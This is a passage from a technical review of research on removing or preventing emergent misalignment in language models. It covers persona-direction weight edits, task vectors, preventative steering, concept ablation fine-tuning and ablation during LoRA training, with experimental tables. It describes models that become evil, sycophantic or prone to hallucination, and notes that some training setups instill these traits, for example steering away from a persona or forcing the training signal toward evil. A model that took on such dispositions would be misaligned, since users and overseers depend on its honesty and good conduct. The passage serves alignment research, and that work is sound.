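The remaining edit projected up to four persona directions from each of the three layers, twelve in all, out of the same six matrices of the healthy model. Nadaf then tested whether the edit had removed the persona or merely suppressed it. The reasoning is that if the persona is gone, bringing it back should take a stronger push. The test has four steps:

- Add the leading persona direction to the activations of the edited and unedited models at doses of 0, 0.075, 0.15, 0.225 and 0.30, and record the misalignment margin at each dose.
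- For each model, find the onset dose, which is the lowest dose that raises the margin more than 4 nats above that model's own level without injection.
- Compare how steeply the margin rises with the dose. A real removal should flatten the response.
- Extract the persona directions again from the edited model, in case the persona has moved somewhere else, and repeat the injections with the new direction.

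| Model | Injected direction | Rise per unit of dose (nats) | Onset dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Original persona | 62.9 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Original persona | 76.4 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Persona extracted after the edit | 76.1 | 0.15 |
| Unedited | Persona extracted after the edit | 63.2 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Random | 1.1 | Not reached |

The edit didn't raise the onset dose by even one grid step, and the edited model responded about 21% more steeply (95% interval 12 to 37%). The persona hadn't moved to a different subspace either. About 97% of the newly extracted directions lay inside the subspace the edit had cleared, compared with well under 1% for random directions.

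The injection results are weaker evidence than they look. The edit changes what six matrices write to the residual stream, but the injection adds the persona direction to the stream directly, and the layers that respond to it are unchanged. The edited model would probably become misaligned again at a similar injection strength even if it no longer produced the direction on its own. The new extraction is more informative because it shows that the rest of the network still produces the direction when a prompt describes a misaligned assistant. But the 97% figure measures only where the new directions point, so the edit could still have weakened the persona.

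The word "relapse" can also mislead. This model had never had harmful fine-tuning, so the edit had no misalignment to remove. The onset dose also marks only a shift in the probabilities of fixed answers, which occurs well before the model visibly misbehaves. At the same dose of 0.15, the unedited model gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time in Nadaf's steering experiment.

Nadaf also gave the edited model a prompt that makes bad behavior seem expected, without injecting anything, to see whether context alone could bring the persona back. The misalignment margin rose above the onset threshold according to the main text, but stayed below it according to the appendix. The list of test conditions doesn't include the unedited model with the same prompt, so the prompt may raise the margin with or without the edit. It is reasonable to worry that context could bring the persona back, since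 retraining can also leave misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, but this result adds little evidence for that.

### Why the edits may have missed

All three edits assume that if the model represents a disposition along v, the weights responsible for it are the ones that write along v, which may not hold. Fine-tuning could change an early layer so that it writes along another direction u, and a later layer that fine-tuning did not change could respond to u by writing along v. Removing v from the fine-tuning update would then have almost no effect.

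Nadaf has some evidence for this explanation. In one harmful fine-tune, a different set of eight directions contained 17.1% of the change to the writing matrices, about a hundred times the share expected by chance. Blocking those directions during training lowered the misalignment margin but also made the model less able to portray bad characters. Nadaf did not try editing them out after training.

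A more direct approach would be to calculate which weights control the component along v. If h is the activation at some layer, the gradient of v·h with respect to the weights gives the effect of a small change in each weight, including effects that pass through other layers. Computing it takes one backward pass per prompt, but Nadaf did not build an edit from it. The failures are therefore evidence against only one way of turning an activation direction into a weight edit. They also come from one researcher working on one model, so they are weak evidence that weight edits can't work.

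### Weight arithmetic

Weight arithmetic avoids this translation problem by finding the trait in the weights to begin with. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model to show the trait and subtracts the original weights from the copy's weights. The difference is called a task vector:

τ = θ(trained to show the trait) − θ(original)

Subtracting a multiple of τ from a model's weights should then reduce the trait. Contrastive weight steering, which Fierro and Roger proposed in 2025, instead fine-tunes one copy of the model toward the trait and another toward its opposite, then takes the difference between their weights. This cancels changes that both copies share, much as contrasting prompts do for persona vectors.

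Removing a trait by subtracting a task vector requires at least one extra fine-tune per trait. A developer with a misaligned model already has one task vector, the difference between that model's weights and its predecessor's, but subtracting all of it restores the predecessor and loses whatever the fine-tuning was meant to teach. The developer would need the extra fine-tune to get a vector for the trait alone.

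Perin and colleagues compared both methods with activation steering and with their own edit, which needs no fine-tuning. They instructed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to show a trait, and a judge model scored from 0 to 100 how strongly each answer showed it.

| Model and trait | No fix | Activation steering | Task vector | Contrastive weight steering | Perin and colleagues' edit |
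|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 95.4 | 58.7 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Llama, hallucination | 97.5 | 79.1 | 26.0 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 92.1 | 53.7 | 32.3 | 24.9 | 14.6 |
| Qwen, evil | 69.9 | 12.8 | 24.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 79.9 | 38.6 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 64.7 | 10.9 | 10.5 | 5.8 | 3.1 |

Contrastive weight steering suppressed the traits well but sometimes badly damaged the model. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, fell from 77.1% to 0.3% after the hallucination edit, and Qwen's fell from 78.5% to 15.7% after the evil edit. Task vectors lowered accuracy by less than two points but left more of the trait in most cases. These comparisons may be unfair to some of the methods because Perin and colleagues chose each method's settings for how well they increased a trait, then reversed the sign. A poor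 result could partly reflect a strength not tuned for suppression.

### Writing subtraction into the weights

The edit that Perin and colleagues propose starts from a trait direction v in the activations, as Nadaf's edits do, but it imitates subtraction instead of ablation. To suppress a trait, it changes a matrix W to

W' = W − αvaᵀ

so the matrix now adds Wx − α(a·x)v to the stream. The vector a determines which inputs trigger the push against v, and the researchers choose it so that typical inputs do. They split W into input directions rᵢ with strengths σᵢ (its singular value decomposition) and average the matrix's inputs over the trait examples to get μ. They then set

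a = Σ sign(μ·rᵢ) σᵢrᵢ

which makes a·μ equal to Σ σᵢ|μ·rᵢ|, a sum that cannot be negative. On the average input, the edit therefore pushes against the trait. It also has the same overall size as W, so α sets the size of the change relative to the original matrix.

This may explain why the edit worked where Nadaf's projection failed. The projection only stops a matrix from contributing to the trait, while pushing in the opposite direction can also cancel contributions from other layers. But the tests were very different. Perin and colleagues took their directions from prompts that elicit a trait, then tested the edit on the same kind of prompt. They didn't try it on a model made misaligned by harmful fine-tuning, or run anything like the reconstitution test.

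Some of the success may come from effects that aren't specific to the targeted trait. In Qwen, the edit against hallucination reduced the evil score from 69.9 to 0.02, lower than the edit against evil did. It also reduced sycophancy to 6.6, possibly because the edit makes the model less responsive to instructions to misbehave of any kind. This would look like success on these tests but wouldn't help with a model that misbehaves without instructions.

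The edits also moved scores in the right direction on other researchers' benchmarks, but by much less. In Llama, the sycophancy edit lowered the score on political questions from 83.5 to 75.3, and the evil edit raised accuracy on a test of moral judgment from 50.1% to 55.5%.

### Editing a single layer

Sycophancy is a useful case because ordinary training produces it unintentionally. Noël reports in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* that it depends heavily on a single MLP matrix in ten of eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Noël edits this matrix by shrinking its dominant singular direction, the one along which it amplifies its input most. The more this direction was shrunk, the less often the models chose the sycophantic answer on multiple-choice questions. Strengthening it produced sycophancy on neutral inputs. In one small model, Gemma-4-E2B-it, shrinking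 the direction also improved reasoning, although aggressive edits damaged capabilities.

Noël's method identifies the target layer from the weights alone, so it doesn't require contrasting prompts or a trait direction. The same analysis sorts models by whether sycophancy is localized, weakly localized or distributed across layers, and predicts whether editing one layer will work. Emergent misalignment may be closer to the distributed case, since the misalignment in Drake and Eberstadt's medical model seemed to come from many components of the weight change. If so, editing a single matrix or direction would not be enough.

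## Why can adding an unwanted trait during fine-tuning keep the model from learning it?

Developers use preventative steering earlier than a weight edit, during the fine-tuning that would otherwise cause the trait. The 2025 paper that introduced persona vectors proposed the method. The developer adds the unwanted trait direction to the model's activations throughout fine-tuning and stops when training ends. If the data contain malicious answers, for example, the developer makes the model more malicious during training so that it will be less malicious afterwards than it would be with ordinary fine-tuning.

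### A model with one number

Suppose that one number measures how strongly a model shows a trait, and that a level of 3 fits the fine-tuning data best. The weights contribute w, which starts at 0, and steering adds a fixed amount c. Fine-tuning changes w to minimize the loss

(w + c − 3)²

which is lowest when w = 3 − c. When the developer removes the steering, the model's trait level is w alone.

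| Steering during training, c | Trait level during training, w + c | Trait level after training, w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | −2 |
| −2 | 3 | 5 |

With c = 3, the steered model already fits the data, so training has no error to correct and the weights learn none of the trait. With c = 5, the steering overshoots and the weights learn −2 to cancel the excess. With c = −2, which steers away from the trait, the weights have to offset the steering as well as fit the data, so they learn 5, more than the 3 they would have learned without steering.

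The slope of the loss with respect to w is 2(w + c − 3). When w = 0, training therefore raises w if c is below 3 and lowers it if c is above 3. The final value doesn't depend on where w starts, so a model that has already learned w = 3 should return to 0 if the developer trains it further on the same data with c = 3.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) sketches a similar explanation for a related method, in which prompts ask for the unwanted behavior during training but not afterwards. The assumption is that training brings the trait to the level that best satisfies the training signal, with or without the request. If the prompt already brings out the trait, training has less to add. Consistent with this, prompts that elicited the behavior more strongly before training led to less of it afterwards.

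The one-number model assumes that the trait lies along a single direction and that training can instill it in no other way. Both assumptions are doubtful, given how much misalignment survived ablation in earlier experiments.

### Does real fine-tuning follow the arithmetic?

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 malicious answers while adding the model's persona vector for evil at layer 20, a method called preventative steering. Ordinary fine-tuning gave an evil score of 91.7 out of 100. Preventative steering at strength 2 lowered it to 33.3, measured after the steering was removed. The protection depends on the vector's direction, since a random vector of the same length left the score at 98% of its ordinary level and a sycophancy vector left it at 95%.

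The researchers also measured which way the training signal pushed the activations at the start of fine-tuning. It pushed them toward evil without steering and away from evil with steering at strength 2. As the researchers raised the strength from zero, the training loss fell to its lowest point at about 0.75 and then rose. The push along the evil direction reversed at almost the same strength. In the one-number model, both changes happen at c = 3, so a strength of about 0.75 corresponds to c = 3.

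At the strength where the steered model best fitted the data, the weights should learn none of the trait, but the real model learned a lot of it. Its evil score was still 63.3 at strength 1 and fell to 2.8 at strength 9, twelve times the best-fitting strength.

Other measurements suggest that the trait doesn't lie along one direction. After training at strength 2, the model's activations with steering turned off lay further from evil along the persona vector than the original model's did, yet 30% of its answers scored 50 or more for evil. In a separate experiment without steering, Grant and colleagues deleted the part of the training signal that lay along the vector, at every layer. If the model could learn evil only along that direction, this should have kept it from learning the trait. But its evil score after one pass through the data was 89.6, compared with 90.0 for ordinary training.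 The score fell to 0.5 when they instead forced that part of the signal to push away from evil.

Preventative steering therefore seems to need more than the cancellation in the one-number model. It has to push against the trait hard enough to offset what the model learns in other ways. Grant and colleagues likewise call the reversed push one cause of the protection among others.

### The cost of stronger steering

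Increasing the strength until the trait almost disappears has a drawback. Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters, so that the data contained a harmless style along with the trait, and repeated the training at several strengths.

| Steering strength | Evil score | Share of letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
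| 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| 6 | 4.3 | 4.1% |
| 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |

At strength 1, the model learned the style almost fully but also kept about two thirds of the evil score. By strength 3, it had lost most of both. A vector for evil has no obvious connection with capital letters, so the one-number model can't explain the loss of the style.

One possible explanation is that strong steering puts the model in such an unusual state that what it learns there carries over poorly once the steering stops. This would fit what happened when Grant and colleagues changed the system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) between training and testing. The evil score of the model steered at strength 2 fell from 33.3 to 4.8, while the score of the ordinarily trained model fell by only 6.7 points. What the model learns while steered seems to be tied partly to the training conditions. If so,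 the model may also lose behavior the developer wanted it to learn, and some of the apparent protection may depend on the test differing from the training.

The protection also varies between traits and models. Grant and colleagues found that steering against hallucination (making up facts) lowered Qwen2.5-7B's trait score only from 99.3 to 86.0, and that steering against evil left Llama-3.1-8B with a score of 55.8. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on data that raised sycophancy or hallucination to between 89% and 100%, and steered at one layer with strengths up to 3. The following amounts of each trait remained at the highest strength.

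| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

These are single runs, but they agree with Grant and colleagues that steering at one layer often leaves much of the trait in place.

Before training, a developer can get some warning that steering may fail by checking which way the training signal pushes along the trait direction, with and without steering. In Qwen3-4B, the signal from the hallucination data already pointed away from the trait before Grant and colleagues added any steering. Steering therefore had nothing to reverse, and it lowered the score only from 99.2 to 98.5. The check also correctly predicted that an evil vector would protect Qwen2.5-7B against sycophancy but that a sycophancy vector would do little against evil. It is not a guarantee, since the hallucination vector strongly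 reversed the signal in Qwen2.5-7B but still gave little protection.

### Learning new facts without learning to make things up

Preventative steering is most useful when the fine-tuning data contain something the developer wants the model to learn, such as new facts. Before fine-tuning, the model has no more basis for stating these facts than for stating fabrications. Training on them may therefore teach it to state things it doesn't know, as well as the facts themselves.

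Two of the researchers who introduced persona vectors tested this in September 2025. They collected 1,000 facts too recent to be in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's training data and rephrased each as 20 short question-and-answer conversations. Fine-tuning on these conversations taught the model the facts but also made it hallucinate more. The researchers then compared two ways of bringing hallucination back to its original level: adding the hallucination vector during fine-tuning, or fine-tuning normally and subtracting the vector as the model ran.

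| Condition | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | About 6% |
| Fine-tuning without steering | 93% |
| Preventative steering, hallucination back to baseline | 79% |
| Subtraction as the model runs, hallucination back to baseline | 37% |

Preventative steering kept 73 of the 87 points of accuracy that ordinary fine-tuning added, while subtraction kept 31. Subtraction also substantially lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while preventative steering largely preserved them. Both methods reduced hallucination to the same level, so the difference in accuracy does not come from one of them being applied more weakly.

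The ordinarily fine-tuned model may rely on its increased tendency to make unsupported claims when it recalls the new facts, which would explain the gap. Subtracting the vector would then suppress the facts along with the fabrications. With preventative steering, the vector supplies that tendency during training, so the weights can store the facts without it. The drop from 93% to 79% suggests that the facts are not fully separated from the tendency.

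The fact experiment got a much better result for hallucination than the other two groups did. It steered at every layer, while the others steered at one, and its data contained true statements, which probably encourage hallucination less than hallucinated answers do. Either difference could explain the better result, but no experiment has tested them separately, and the result comes from one model and one set of facts.

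Research on teaching models useful skills gives some independent support for the idea that a temporary vector can supply part of what the weights would otherwise learn. Chen, Vyas and colleagues (*Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, 2026) measured how a model's activations differed between a reference answer and its own answer to the same question. They shifted the activations toward the reference during fine-tuning and removed the shift for testing. Qwen2.5-1.5B then solved 64.1% of grade-school math problems, compared with 59.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 54.8% when the shift used random vectors.

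Adding the vector during testing as well removed the gain. Under the one-number model, this may be because the vector supplies incidental differences between the reference answers and the model's own, such as wording, so the weights don't need to learn them. Adding the vector during testing would then restore those differences, making the model behave much as it would after ordinary fine-tuning. The experiment did not test this explanation directly, and it concerned math ability rather than a harmful trait.

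### What if the data are harmless?

A developer who doesn't know whether the data would cause a problem may want to use preventative steering as a precaution. The one-number model suggests that doing this with harmless data risks leaving the language model with less of the trait than it had before fine-tuning. If harmless data fit best at a trait level of 0, then (w + c)² is lowest at w = −c, so steering with c = 3 trains w to −3.

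The same two researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with correct medical answers and with answers that the model had written itself. Without steering, neither dataset increased evil, sycophancy or hallucination. With steering, the evil score stayed at zero, and sycophancy and hallucination fell to almost zero, which is the direction the arithmetic predicts. MMLU scores barely changed.

The small change in MMLU suggests that preventative steering largely preserves general knowledge, but MMLU measures little else. It would not detect whether a model with almost no sycophancy had become needlessly disagreeable, or whether one with almost no hallucination had stopped offering reasonable guesses. Tang and colleagues found that preventative steering can change how often a model refuses harmful requests while its MMLU score stays nearly constant.

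### Steering away from the trait can backfire

Subtracting a harmful direction during fine-tuning, as in the c = −2 row of the first table, would be an easy mistake to make. Subtracting such a direction from a finished model usually reduces misbehavior, so a developer might expect the same effect during fine-tuning.

Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned all the weights of a 7B Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice, with and without steering away from the persona direction throughout training. Averaged over three random seeds, the broad misalignment rate was 24.2% with ordinary fine-tuning and 49.7% with steering. Steering raised the rate by between 23 and 27 percentage points for every seed, with 800 answers per condition for each seed.

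The rate also rose with steering strength. In one run, it increased almost linearly, from 24.0% without steering to 37.8% at strength 2 and 51.2% at strength 4. Steering with a random vector of the same size gave 15.5% to 19.4%, at or below the rate of the matching unsteered run, so the rise depends on the persona direction. The one-number model doesn't predict a fall under random steering, but a loss of coherence, which also lowers this rate, might explain some of it.

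Drake and Eberstadt call this result the mirror image of preventative steering and explain it in the same way, by saying that the weights compensate for what the steering takes away. Part of the experiment by Grant and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained a model on harmless answers but forced the training signal to push toward evil at every layer, and the model scored 97.7 for evil. Training pressure along a trait direction can therefore create the trait even when the data does not encourage it, although the forced push also made the model less coherent. By the same logic, steering away from a trait while training on harmless data could teach that trait to a healthy model.

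Drake and Eberstadt also steered toward the persona while fine-tuning on insecure code, and found no more misalignment than with random steering. They conclude that a direction can cause misalignment when added to a running model even if adding it during training doesn't teach the model to be misaligned. A simpler explanation, based on the one-number model, is that adding the trait during training reduces what the weights need to learn, so there was little reason to expect more misalignment afterward. The test is also weak because insecure code caused little misalignment in the 7B model in the first place.

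The inversion is well controlled, but nobody has repeated it in a 32B model or with other data. It applies to subtracting a fixed amount of the trait direction. Ablating the direction throughout fine-tuning instead keeps its component at zero however the weights change, so there is no constant offset for those changes to cancel.

### Steering inside reinforcement learning

In all these experiments, the model learns by imitating fixed answers. In reinforcement learning, it instead writes its own answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. *VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added steering vectors to this process, but to teach a wanted behavior rather than block an unwanted one.

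For each question, their method samples a group of answers at different steering strengths, for example −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. The reward for an answer is

task reward + α × steering strength

where α sets how much the developer values the behavior. An answer that is correct and that the model wrote under strong steering toward the behavior therefore earns the most. Training then makes the better answers in the group more likely for the model without steering.

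That last step explains why steering toward a behavior teaches it in VSPO, while preventative steering keeps the model from learning it. In preventative steering, the vector is present when training measures the model's error, so the weights only have to learn what the vector doesn't already supply. In VSPO, the vector affects which answers the model samples, but the model has to learn to produce them without it, so the weights have to absorb the vector's whole effect. Whether a developer should steer toward or away from a harmful trait depends on whether the update applies to the steered model or the unsteered one.

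Zhang and colleagues tested VSPO on math and general reasoning questions, targeting four behaviors that included longer or shorter answers and resistance to misleading context. They report that it controlled these behaviors better than adding a reward for the behavior alone, and that accuracy stayed the same or improved. Resistance to misleading context is the closest of the four to removing a fault such as sycophancy, but they did not try to repair a misaligned model. Their results are therefore evidence that training can move a steering effect into the weights, but they only suggest how to remove a harmful disposition.

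### When does prevention count as a fix?

If a developer diagnoses misalignment only after fine-tuning, the straightforward remedy is to return to the model from before the harmful fine-tune and repeat the run with steering. This requires the earlier weights, the training data and enough computing power for another run. That is easy for the small models in these studies, and Grant and colleagues' runs took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor. Repeating a long training run on a large commercial model would cost far more, and someone who has only downloaded the finished weights may be unable to repeat it at all.

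Even when the developer can rerun fine-tuning, steering may not be the best option. If the developer can find the examples that caused the trait, removing them avoids the side effects of steering. Little is lost by discarding a dataset that consists entirely of bad medical advice, for example. Preventative steering makes more sense when the model learns both the trait and something useful from the same examples, as with the new facts, or when the developer can't tell which examples are responsible.

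Grant and colleagues also found a way to use the method without returning to the earlier model. They took a model that already scored 91.7 for evil and trained it further on the same malicious data. Without steering, its score stayed at 91.4. With steering, it ended 61.0 points lower at strength 2 and 88.4 points lower at strength 9. At every strength they tried on both models, the reduction was within 2.8 points of the protection the same steering gave a healthy model. The one-number model predicts this, since the final w depends on the data and the steering but not on the starting point.

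In that form, the method treats a model that already has the disposition. The developer still has to train on harmful data, and in the capital-letters experiment, a steering strength high enough to remove nearly all of the trait also blocked the harmless style. The treated model had learned its malice from the same data used to treat it, so the result doesn't show whether substitute data would work if the original were missing.

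## What happens when the direction is ablated throughout fine-tuning?

A developer can ablate the trait direction during fine-tuning by projecting it out of the activations on every forward pass, and stop doing so when training ends. This makes the direction unavailable during training, whereas preventative steering supplies the unwanted trait so that the weights don't need to learn it.

Three sets of experiments have tested ablating the direction throughout fine-tuning as a way to prevent emergent misalignment. All three found much less broad misalignment than after ordinary fine-tuning, but their results differ on whether the model can still learn the narrow task.

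### Concept ablation fine-tuning

kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) proposed the method in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. Concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT, has five steps:

- Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and record its activations, either on the training data or on its own answers to generic chat prompts.
- Break the activations down into candidate directions. One option is principal component analysis, which takes the differences between the fine-tuned and original models' activations and finds the directions along which they vary most. The other is to use the latents of a sparse autoencoder.
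- Read the texts on which each candidate is most active, and mark the candidates that represent an unwanted concept. A language model can do this reading more cheaply, but so far less well than a person.
- Fine-tune the original model on the same data while projecting out the marked directions.
- Remove the projection and run the model normally.

None of these steps requires an example of the misbehavior. That matters if a model behaves well whenever its developer tests it, because the developer then has no bad answers to learn from. Someone still has to recognize an unwanted concept when reading about it, and then fine-tune the model a second time.

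The researchers tested CAFT on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, fine-tuning both on insecure code. Some of the directions they marked for ablation were active on text about illegal activities, violence or secrets. Ablating principal components reduced misalignment 18-fold in Qwen and 6-fold in Mistral, which the researchers summarize as a tenfold reduction. Ablating latents reduced misalignment less in both models. The models still learned to write insecure code, with no reported loss of performance on that task.

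A model that learned less from the insecure code would also be less misaligned, so kh4dien and colleagues compared CAFT with training on fewer examples. Among models whose code was equally vulnerable, those trained with CAFT were much less misaligned. Ablating the candidate directions that a researcher had picked out by reading reduced misalignment more than ablating random candidates or the highest-ranked ones, so the interpretation step seems worth the effort.

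CAFT also worked on some problems unrelated to misalignment. In one task, the model had to choose the pronoun that fit a sentence grammatically, but in every training example a stereotype about the person's profession pointed to the same answer, so the data did not determine which rule the model should learn. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model failed when the stereotype pointed to the wrong pronoun. Ablating directions for gender and profession during fine-tuning improved its accuracy. Across tasks of this kind, accuracy rose in some cases from near 0% to near 100%. CAFT failed on a task that required distinguishing questions about subject-verb agreement from questions about pronouns, because the researchers could not find separate directions for such similar concepts.

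CAFT only prevents a model from using certain directions and does not specify what it should learn instead. If the marked directions miss part of the concept, the model may still learn the concept through that part, and it may also generalize badly in a way nobody anticipated. kh4dien and colleagues expect that training on examples of good behavior would work better against emergent misalignment. They recommend CAFT for cases where such examples are unavailable.

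### Activations or gradients?

Projecting out a direction during training has two effects. It changes the activations that later layers receive, and it changes the gradient that earlier layers receive. The gradient is the training signal, which shows how the loss would change if each activation changed. If g is the gradient arriving from later layers and v is the trait direction, scaled to length one, then

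activation: h becomes h − (v·h)v

gradient: g becomes g − (v·g)v

Earlier layers therefore get no gradient that would move the activations along v. Casademunt later separated the two effects by applying one without the other. Suppose v = (1, 0), h = (3, 4), and the gradient arriving from later layers is (−2, 1) in every case.

| Version | Activation passed to later layers | Gradient passed to earlier layers |
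|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | (3, 4) | (−2, 1) |
| CAFT | (0, 4) | (0, 1) |
| Ablate activations only | (0, 4) | (−2, 1) |
| Ablate gradients only | (3, 4) | (0, 1) |

In one of the two models from the insecure-code experiment, ablating only the activations worked almost as well as CAFT, while ablating only the gradients did not work. In the other, ablating only the activations did not reduce misalignment, while ablating only the gradients gave most of CAFT's benefit.

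A likely reason is that ablation sets the component along the trait direction to zero, which may not be its normal value in a healthy model. If the component along an evil direction is normally −2, ablation pushes the model 2 units toward evil and so works partly as preventative steering. *Persona Vectors* proposes this explanation for its CAFT results on evil and sycophancy. If the component is normally +2, ablation pushes the model away from evil, and any benefit has to come from blocking gradients along that direction.

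A follow-up test supports this. It replaced the ablation with constant steering, based on the average component along the ablated directions. Steering in the same direction as the ablation reduced misalignment in the model where ablating activations had been enough, and steering in the opposite direction reduced it in the other model. Both models needed steering at three to five times the average component to get close to the full effect, so steering only roughly matches ablation. Nobody had yet checked directly whether adding these directions while each model runs makes it more or less misaligned.

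It is less clear why blocking the gradients was enough in only one model. Even if training doesn't push earlier layers to write more along v, later layers can learn to respond more strongly to the existing component along v, or the model can learn to use a different misaligned direction. Perhaps only the other model had an easy alternative.

Fixing the component at any constant blocks the gradient equally well, so a developer can choose the value for its other effects. Fixing it at the healthy model's average would avoid accidentally pushing the model in either direction, while fixing it somewhat higher would combine ablation with preventative steering. Neither variant has a published test on emergent misalignment yet.

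### Ablating a persona found before the harmful training

When CAFT uses principal components, it takes its directions from a model that has already become misaligned. Nadaf instead used the persona directions found in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning, projected them out while the model trained on risky financial advice with LoRA, and removed the projection before testing.

The table gives the broad misalignment rate and the narrow adherence, which is the share of answers on the training topic that show the reckless behavior in the training data. The misalignment rate in each of the first three rows is based on 2,100 answers combined from three training runs, and the rate in the last row is based on 700.

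| Fine-tuning on risky advice | Broad misalignment | Narrow adherence |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 27.7% | 0.902 |
| Persona subspace ablated | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| Random subspace ablated | 27.5% | 0.894 |
| Persona subspace ablated, assistant direction left in place | 0.0% | 0.002 |

None of the ablated model's answers counted as misaligned in any of the 83 groups of test questions, and its answers were more coherent than those of the ordinary fine-tune (96.3 compared with 85.9 out of 100). The result was the same with advice about extreme sports, where 25.9% of answers were misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning. After a second pass over the data, 0.024% of the ablated model's answers were misaligned, compared with 25.3% for the ordinary fine-tune. In another group's experiment, a penalty on misalignment latents had stopped working by that point.

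Removing a random subspace made almost no difference, so the effect of removing the persona subspace doesn't come merely from the number of dimensions removed. However, the model uses the random subspace much less than the persona subspace. All the random runs also used the same subspace, so they show little about how much the effect varies between random subspaces.

### What did the projection remove?

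Nadaf had set a target in advance that the ablated model's narrow adherence should stay within 5 points of the ordinary fine-tune's. It missed that target by 90 points. However, the same judge's alignment score determines both columns of the table. An answer to an unrelated question counts as broadly misaligned if it scores below 30, and an answer about finance counts as adhering to the training data if it scores below 50. Anything that raises alignment scores everywhere will therefore reduce both figures, whatever its effect on learning, so the miss doesn't show that the projection destroyed the model's ability to learn the task.

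For the same reason, the controls that kept their narrow task are not reassuring. A model fine-tuned on harmless data under the same projection had perfect adherence, but adherence there means giving aligned answers, which the projection encourages anyway. The model trained with the random subspace ablated also kept its task, but its alignment hadn't changed, so there was no reason to expect its adherence to change.

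One possible explanation for the result is that reckless financial advice and the broad misbehavior express the same disposition, in which case no fix could remove one and keep the other. Another is that the projection removed the model's capacity to represent a bad character, which would also make it worse at writing fiction. Asking the model to portray a villain would distinguish these explanations, but Nadaf did not run that test on this model.

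The model may also have learned very little from the data. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts at the standard questions, so a model that had learned nothing would look much like the ablated one. Nadaf argues that an undertrained model would have become incoherent or picked up misalignment late in training, whereas this one stayed coherent and gave 0.0% misaligned answers at every checkpoint. But a model that had learned nothing would also give those results. The training loss would help distinguish the two cases, since a loss close to the ordinary fine-tune's would show that the ablated model had fitted the data in some other way.

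This uncertainty also affects how to interpret the gap between ablation during training and ablation afterward. Applying the same projection to an already fine-tuned model at inference removed only 36% of the misalignment. Perhaps harmful training creates several mechanisms that produce misbehavior, and none of them forms if the persona is unavailable from the start. Or the projection may mainly have kept the model from learning the training data, which would be a simpler explanation for the gap.

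The persona subspace overlaps with the assistant direction, so the projection might have worked by disturbing the model's ordinary assistant behavior. Nadaf tested this with a run that left the assistant direction in place, removing the overlap from the persona directions before projecting them out. Misalignment still fell to 0.0%, and the average alignment score was 92.4, compared with 34.0 for the ordinary fine-tune. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the part of the subspace shared with the assistant direction. However, the remaining part could still represent bad characters in general, and the narrow task disappeared in this run as well.

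CAFT's result on code is more informative on this point, because a judge can score a program's vulnerability separately from an answer's alignment. Code may also be an easier case, because a model can write insecure code without being malicious, for example through carelessness, while it is hard to give reckless advice without being reckless.

### Restricting the weights instead

A developer might expect to get the same protection by preventing the weights from learning to write the persona. Nadaf tested this with LoRA, whose update to a matrix is the product BA of two thin matrices, with B determining which directions the update can write to. At every training step, Nadaf projected the persona directions out of the gradient for B:

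∇B becomes (I − UUᵀ)∇B

where the columns of U are the persona directions from all three layers. The experiment trained only the matrices that write to the residual stream. The filter had no effect: broad misalignment was 26.6% with it and 26.7% without it, and narrow adherence was 0.819 and 0.801.

Nadaf's filter resembles the gradient-only version of CAFT, which worked in one model, but it blocks much less. CAFT removes v from the gradient at a layer's output, so no earlier layer receives a signal to increase the activations along v, directly or indirectly. Nadaf's filter only stops the trained matrices from writing along v directly, so training can still raise the component along v indirectly. This may also be why the weight edits after training failed.

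Nadaf also tried the opposite filter, which let B change only along the persona directions. Misalignment still reached 11.5%, with a narrow adherence of 0.507. Writing along these directions can therefore produce some of the misalignment, though the model can also become misaligned without it.

Another constraint used directions taken from the weights. Nadaf combined the weight changes of three published misaligned models, found the eight directions those changes wrote to most, and kept a new harmful fine-tune from writing to them. The log-probability margin for misaligned answers fell by 0.541, compared with 0.149 for a random subspace of the same size. The evidence for a real reduction is borderline, with p = 0.033 when every test item is counted separately and p = 0.052 when similar prompts are grouped. In the judged answers, misalignment fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%.

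The constraint reduced misalignment by a barely detectable amount but removed more than half of the model's ability to portray a capable bad character on request. A similar margin for this ability fell from 9.31 to 3.50, while the random constraint left it at 9.56. This suggests that harmful fine-tuning and villain-writing use some of the same weight directions, which makes it more worrying that the ablated model was not tested on writing villains.

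### Ablation during low-rank fine-tuning

Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code with rank-32 LoRA, projecting out a single persona direction in a band of late layers throughout training. Without ablation, the trained model gave misaligned answers 4.75% of the time (about 38 of 800 answers). The rate was 1.6% (about 13 of 800) with the persona direction ablated and 4.4% (about 35 of 800) with a random direction ablated.

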